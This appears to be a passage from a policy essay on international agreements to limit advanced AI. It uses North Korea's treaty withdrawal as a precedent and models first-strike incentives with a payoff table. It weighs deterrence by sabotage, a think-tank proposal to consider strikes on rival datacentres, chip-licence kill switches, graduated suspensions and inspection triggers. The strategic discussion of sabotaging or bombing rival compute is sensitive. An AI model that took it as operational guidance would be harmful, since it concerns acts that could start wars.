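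After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect, but the dispute continued. In 1994, American officials considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but a strike could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. Instead, they made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

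That deal broke down in late 2002, when the US accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. Finke notes that it gave hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as its reasons. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

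The other parties had more than a decade of warning between the mismatched samples and the withdrawal, and almost four more years before the test. They never used force, because *C* included a possible war in a city of about ten million people, and North Korea's first few weapons did not seem to justify that risk. Their hesitation was probably sensible. A government facing an AI project might find *C* just as frightening and have weeks to decide instead of years.

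A state could easily copy North Korea's legal manoeuvre by giving notice of withdrawal during one crisis, suspending it a day before it took effect, and leaving on one day's notice in a later crisis. An AI agreement should therefore say that a suspended notice lapses and that a state must give the full period of notice again if it later decides to leave. The agreement should also say whether a state may leave while inspectors are investigating it, since North Korea first gave notice when inspectors were asking it difficult questions.

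### The fear of going second

Once the agreement has clearly collapsed, each side may rush to use a switch it had hesitated to use before. It may fear that if it waits, its rival will disable the switch by breaking the locks, attacking the signing service, or persuading a host country to expel the people who guard the destruction mechanism. It may also fear losing its own compute if the rival shuts down its datacentres first.

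Game theorists use a payoff table for this kind of problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) borrows the method from nuclear strategy to model the race between the US and China. The table here is a much simpler illustration with invented numbers. Zero is the payoff when both sides hold back, and negative numbers are losses.

| | China waits | China acts |
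|---|---|---|
| **The US waits** | US 0, China 0 | US −100, China −30 |
| **The US acts** | US −30, China −100 | US −60, China −60 |

Both countries do best if both wait. But if the Americans expect China to act, they would rather act too and lose 60 than wait and lose 100. Suppose they think China will act with probability *q*. On average, they then lose 100*q* if they wait and 30 × (1 − *q*) + 60*q*, or 30 + 30*q*, if they act. Acting is better if *q* is above 30/70, or about 43%.

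This can happen even if neither side has cheated. The Americans might begin with *q* at 20% and then learn that Chinese troops have moved towards the American datacentres in Mongolia. If the news raises *q* to 45%, they should act. Chinese officials may have sent the troops only as a precaution, but they can make the same calculation and guess what the Americans are thinking, so their own *q* rises as well.

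Making the switches hard to knock out would give both sides less reason to strike first. If the US could still stop China's chips after losing its own, China would gain very little by striking first. Suppose the side that acts first loses 50 and the side that waits loses 70. The critical value of *q* then rises from 43% to 83%. If retaliation is certain and equal, so that both sides lose 60 whoever moves first, neither ever gains by moving first.

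Chip operating licences do well by this standard. A government whose datacentres have all stopped can still refuse to sign licences for the other side's, provided that its private keys survive. A switch that depends on sending soldiers to Mongolia does badly, because the side that moves second may find the route blocked. Seizure is worse still, because it can reward striking first. If capturing the rival's chips intact were worth 40 to the side that struck first, its loss of 30 would become a gain of 10, and it would do better by striking whether or not it expected the other side to wait.

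The chips in cold storage would also reassure a government that waited too long, because it could not lose everything. But they would reassure the US much more than China, which would have only about a tenth as many.

### What deters a race after the collapse

If neither side uses its switch, or a switch fails, the two countries return to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where each can only threaten to sabotage the other. Some governments might accept a weak agreement on the theory that this threat would restrain everybody if the agreement failed, so criticisms of the theory matter here.

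Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence theory into three claims, using the example of China sabotaging an American project. The first is that China expects to lose its great-power status or its ruling party if only the US has superintelligence. The second is that China does enough damage to set the project back by at least six months. The third is that the US gives way instead of fighting. Delaney estimates their probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier claims hold, which gives the theory about a one-in-four chance of describing what will happen.

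Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to strike. A missile launch is a single event, but a company can expand its datacentres and automate its research gradually, with no one step that seems worth a war. Even if spies learn what a project is doing, nobody may be able to predict what it will lead to. A sudden advance in algorithms could also take a rival by surprise. Stokes similarly warns in the CNAS report that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor something outsiders can observe.

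Defenders of the theory answer that a threat can work without a precise limit. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, so they are more careful. A state could also begin with minor cyberattacks, which would show its rival where the limit lay and leave time to negotiate. If AI took months or years to transform its own development, a competent intelligence service would probably notice.

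These replies explain why a racing state might be cautious, but they are weaker on why its rival would ever strike. The rival must still decide at some point that its evidence is good enough, and the officials in the two-week example never did. It also takes time to send a message through small attacks, so the approach works best when the race is slow.

The other main criticism is that sabotage could lead to war. Datacentres support the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them might look like the start of a larger attack. Missiles would be especially risky for China, because the Americans apparently could not tell whether one of its long-range missiles carried a nuclear warhead until it landed. The usual reply is that China could start with hacking and deniable sabotage, and that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning the AI race. China might also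 offer to limit its own AI in return. This might still not help if American leaders thought that giving way looked weak, which Delaney considers a real possibility.

### Stokes's proposal

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, the American analyst Stokes considered how the US should respond if China were ahead in AI. Stokes recommends that the government hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, tracking what goes into the most capable systems, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with both China and allies.

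Most of the attention went to military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind might try sabotage, either by sending people into the other side's facilities or by cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The report also discusses bombing Chinese datacentres with conventional weapons. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

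Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, answered that if the US attacked China's datacentres, Chinese missiles would hit the American homeland and not only targets in Asia, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu does not speak for the government, but American planners would be unwise to leave such a response out of *C*.

An exercise commits nobody to a strike, and working through the consequences may well make officials more reluctant to order one. They might usefully discover, for instance, that they could not say what evidence would justify an attack. But to Beijing, a rival that is visibly rehearsing has a higher *q* in the payoff table, so planning that makes sense for each side separately can push both towards acting first. During an agreement, the two governments could reduce this danger by jointly rehearsing the steps short of force and by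 telling each other that they have separate war plans, which each will assume anyway.

### Suspending first and arguing afterwards

Graduated steps help because they lower *C*. In the two-week example, officials who could only destroy China's datacentres never had good enough evidence to justify it. If they could instead suspend all of them for three days, with *C* at 1, they could act on slight evidence on day 2 and use the three days to collect more.

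Leaving Colossus 2 idle for three days wastes about $59 million if its cost is spread over five years, as in the drill example. Destroying it wastes up to 600 times as much. The true ratio depends on what customers lose. A suspension that ruined a hospital's work would do other harm, but it would still cost far less than destruction.

Diplomats would normally start with a protest, then sanctions, then a partial shutdown, and so on. That order takes too long if a race lasts two weeks, and stopping part of a rival's compute achieves little. It seems better to make the early step complete but reversible:

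| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The inspected government explains the anomaly | 24 hours |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit any site they choose | 48 hours |
| Suspension | Licences stop for all the post-deal chips, and the owner may suspend the other side's in return | Up to 14 days |
| Disabling | The chips stay off until both governments agree to restart them | No limit |
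| Destruction | The switch holder orders the fuses to blow | Only if the owner tries to break the locks or seize the site |

With daily licences, a suspension would take full effect about three and a half days after the anomaly, when it could still prevent three-quarters of the loss. If each government suspended the other's licences, neither side's post-deal chips would run while the two argued. Neither would be falling behind at its declared sites, and both would be losing money, giving them a decent incentive to settle.

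The steps give a dishonest owner some warning. It could use the three days to copy model weights to a hidden site or start trying to defeat the locks. A long mutual suspension would also favour whichever side had the larger secret project. A government that suspects, perhaps correctly, that the other side has one might refuse to suspend its own compute.

### Triggers that both sides can see

Agreed triggers would replace some of the argument about *p* with a rule. They should concern access rather than danger, because experts could argue for months about whether a new training method might start an intelligence explosion. They can quickly check whether a guard turned an inspector away, a camera was off for a day or 10,000 chips were missing from a building.

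Finke found much the same trade-off when comparing conditions for relaxing an agreement. A condition that everybody can check tends to measure the real risk poorly, and better measures are hard to check. Parties may also manipulate a condition. If the limit on AI could rise only after a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limit low could cause one. An access trigger can be manipulated too. An owner can stay just inside the rule, and a saboteur who wanted the agreement to fail could cut a camera's cable.

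Accidents would set off triggers too. If each of 150 sites had a 1% chance each year of accidentally losing its monitoring for a day, the chance of at least one such failure a year would be 78%. A trigger that led straight to destruction would therefore be reckless, but one that required an inspection within 48 hours, and allowed a suspension if the inspection did not happen, would cause a manageable number of disrupted weeks. Burying or fortifying a new datacentre might be another good trigger, because a state that expected to keep the agreement would have little reason to pay for it, and satellites can see the digging.

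### What should expire

Automatic expiry appeals to governments that dislike permanent commitments, and it makes clear when the agreement ends. Finke rates fixed time limits highly for being easy to verify and for having worked in earlier treaties, but poorly for tracking the real risk. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the last years to prepare a larger development effort, and the end date gives opponents of the agreement a date to focus their lobbying on.

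Under Plan A, a fixed end date would be worse than Finke's version. If the restrictions expired after compute had grown a hundredfold, everyone would be free to race on the same day, and every switch holder would have a reason to use its switch the day before. A fixed term suits an agreement that keeps the stock of chips roughly constant.

Where countries do build, permission to run the new chips should expire unless renewed, while the restrictions stay in force. Chip licences already work this way, so if an official cannot decide whether the evidence is good enough and does nothing, the result is a suspension instead of a race. To protect the owner from a switch holder who acted too early, each suspension could also end after 14 days unless the holder published its evidence and renewed it. As in a drill, a third country could hold the restart licences.

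Expiring permissions do not remove the threshold. A government that signs every day for several years will probably automate the signing. An official would then have to decide whether to turn the automation off, weighing the same *C* and *L* as before. To keep renewal a deliberate choice, the parties could require a named person in each government to approve the renewals by hand once a month, after reading the inspectors' latest report.
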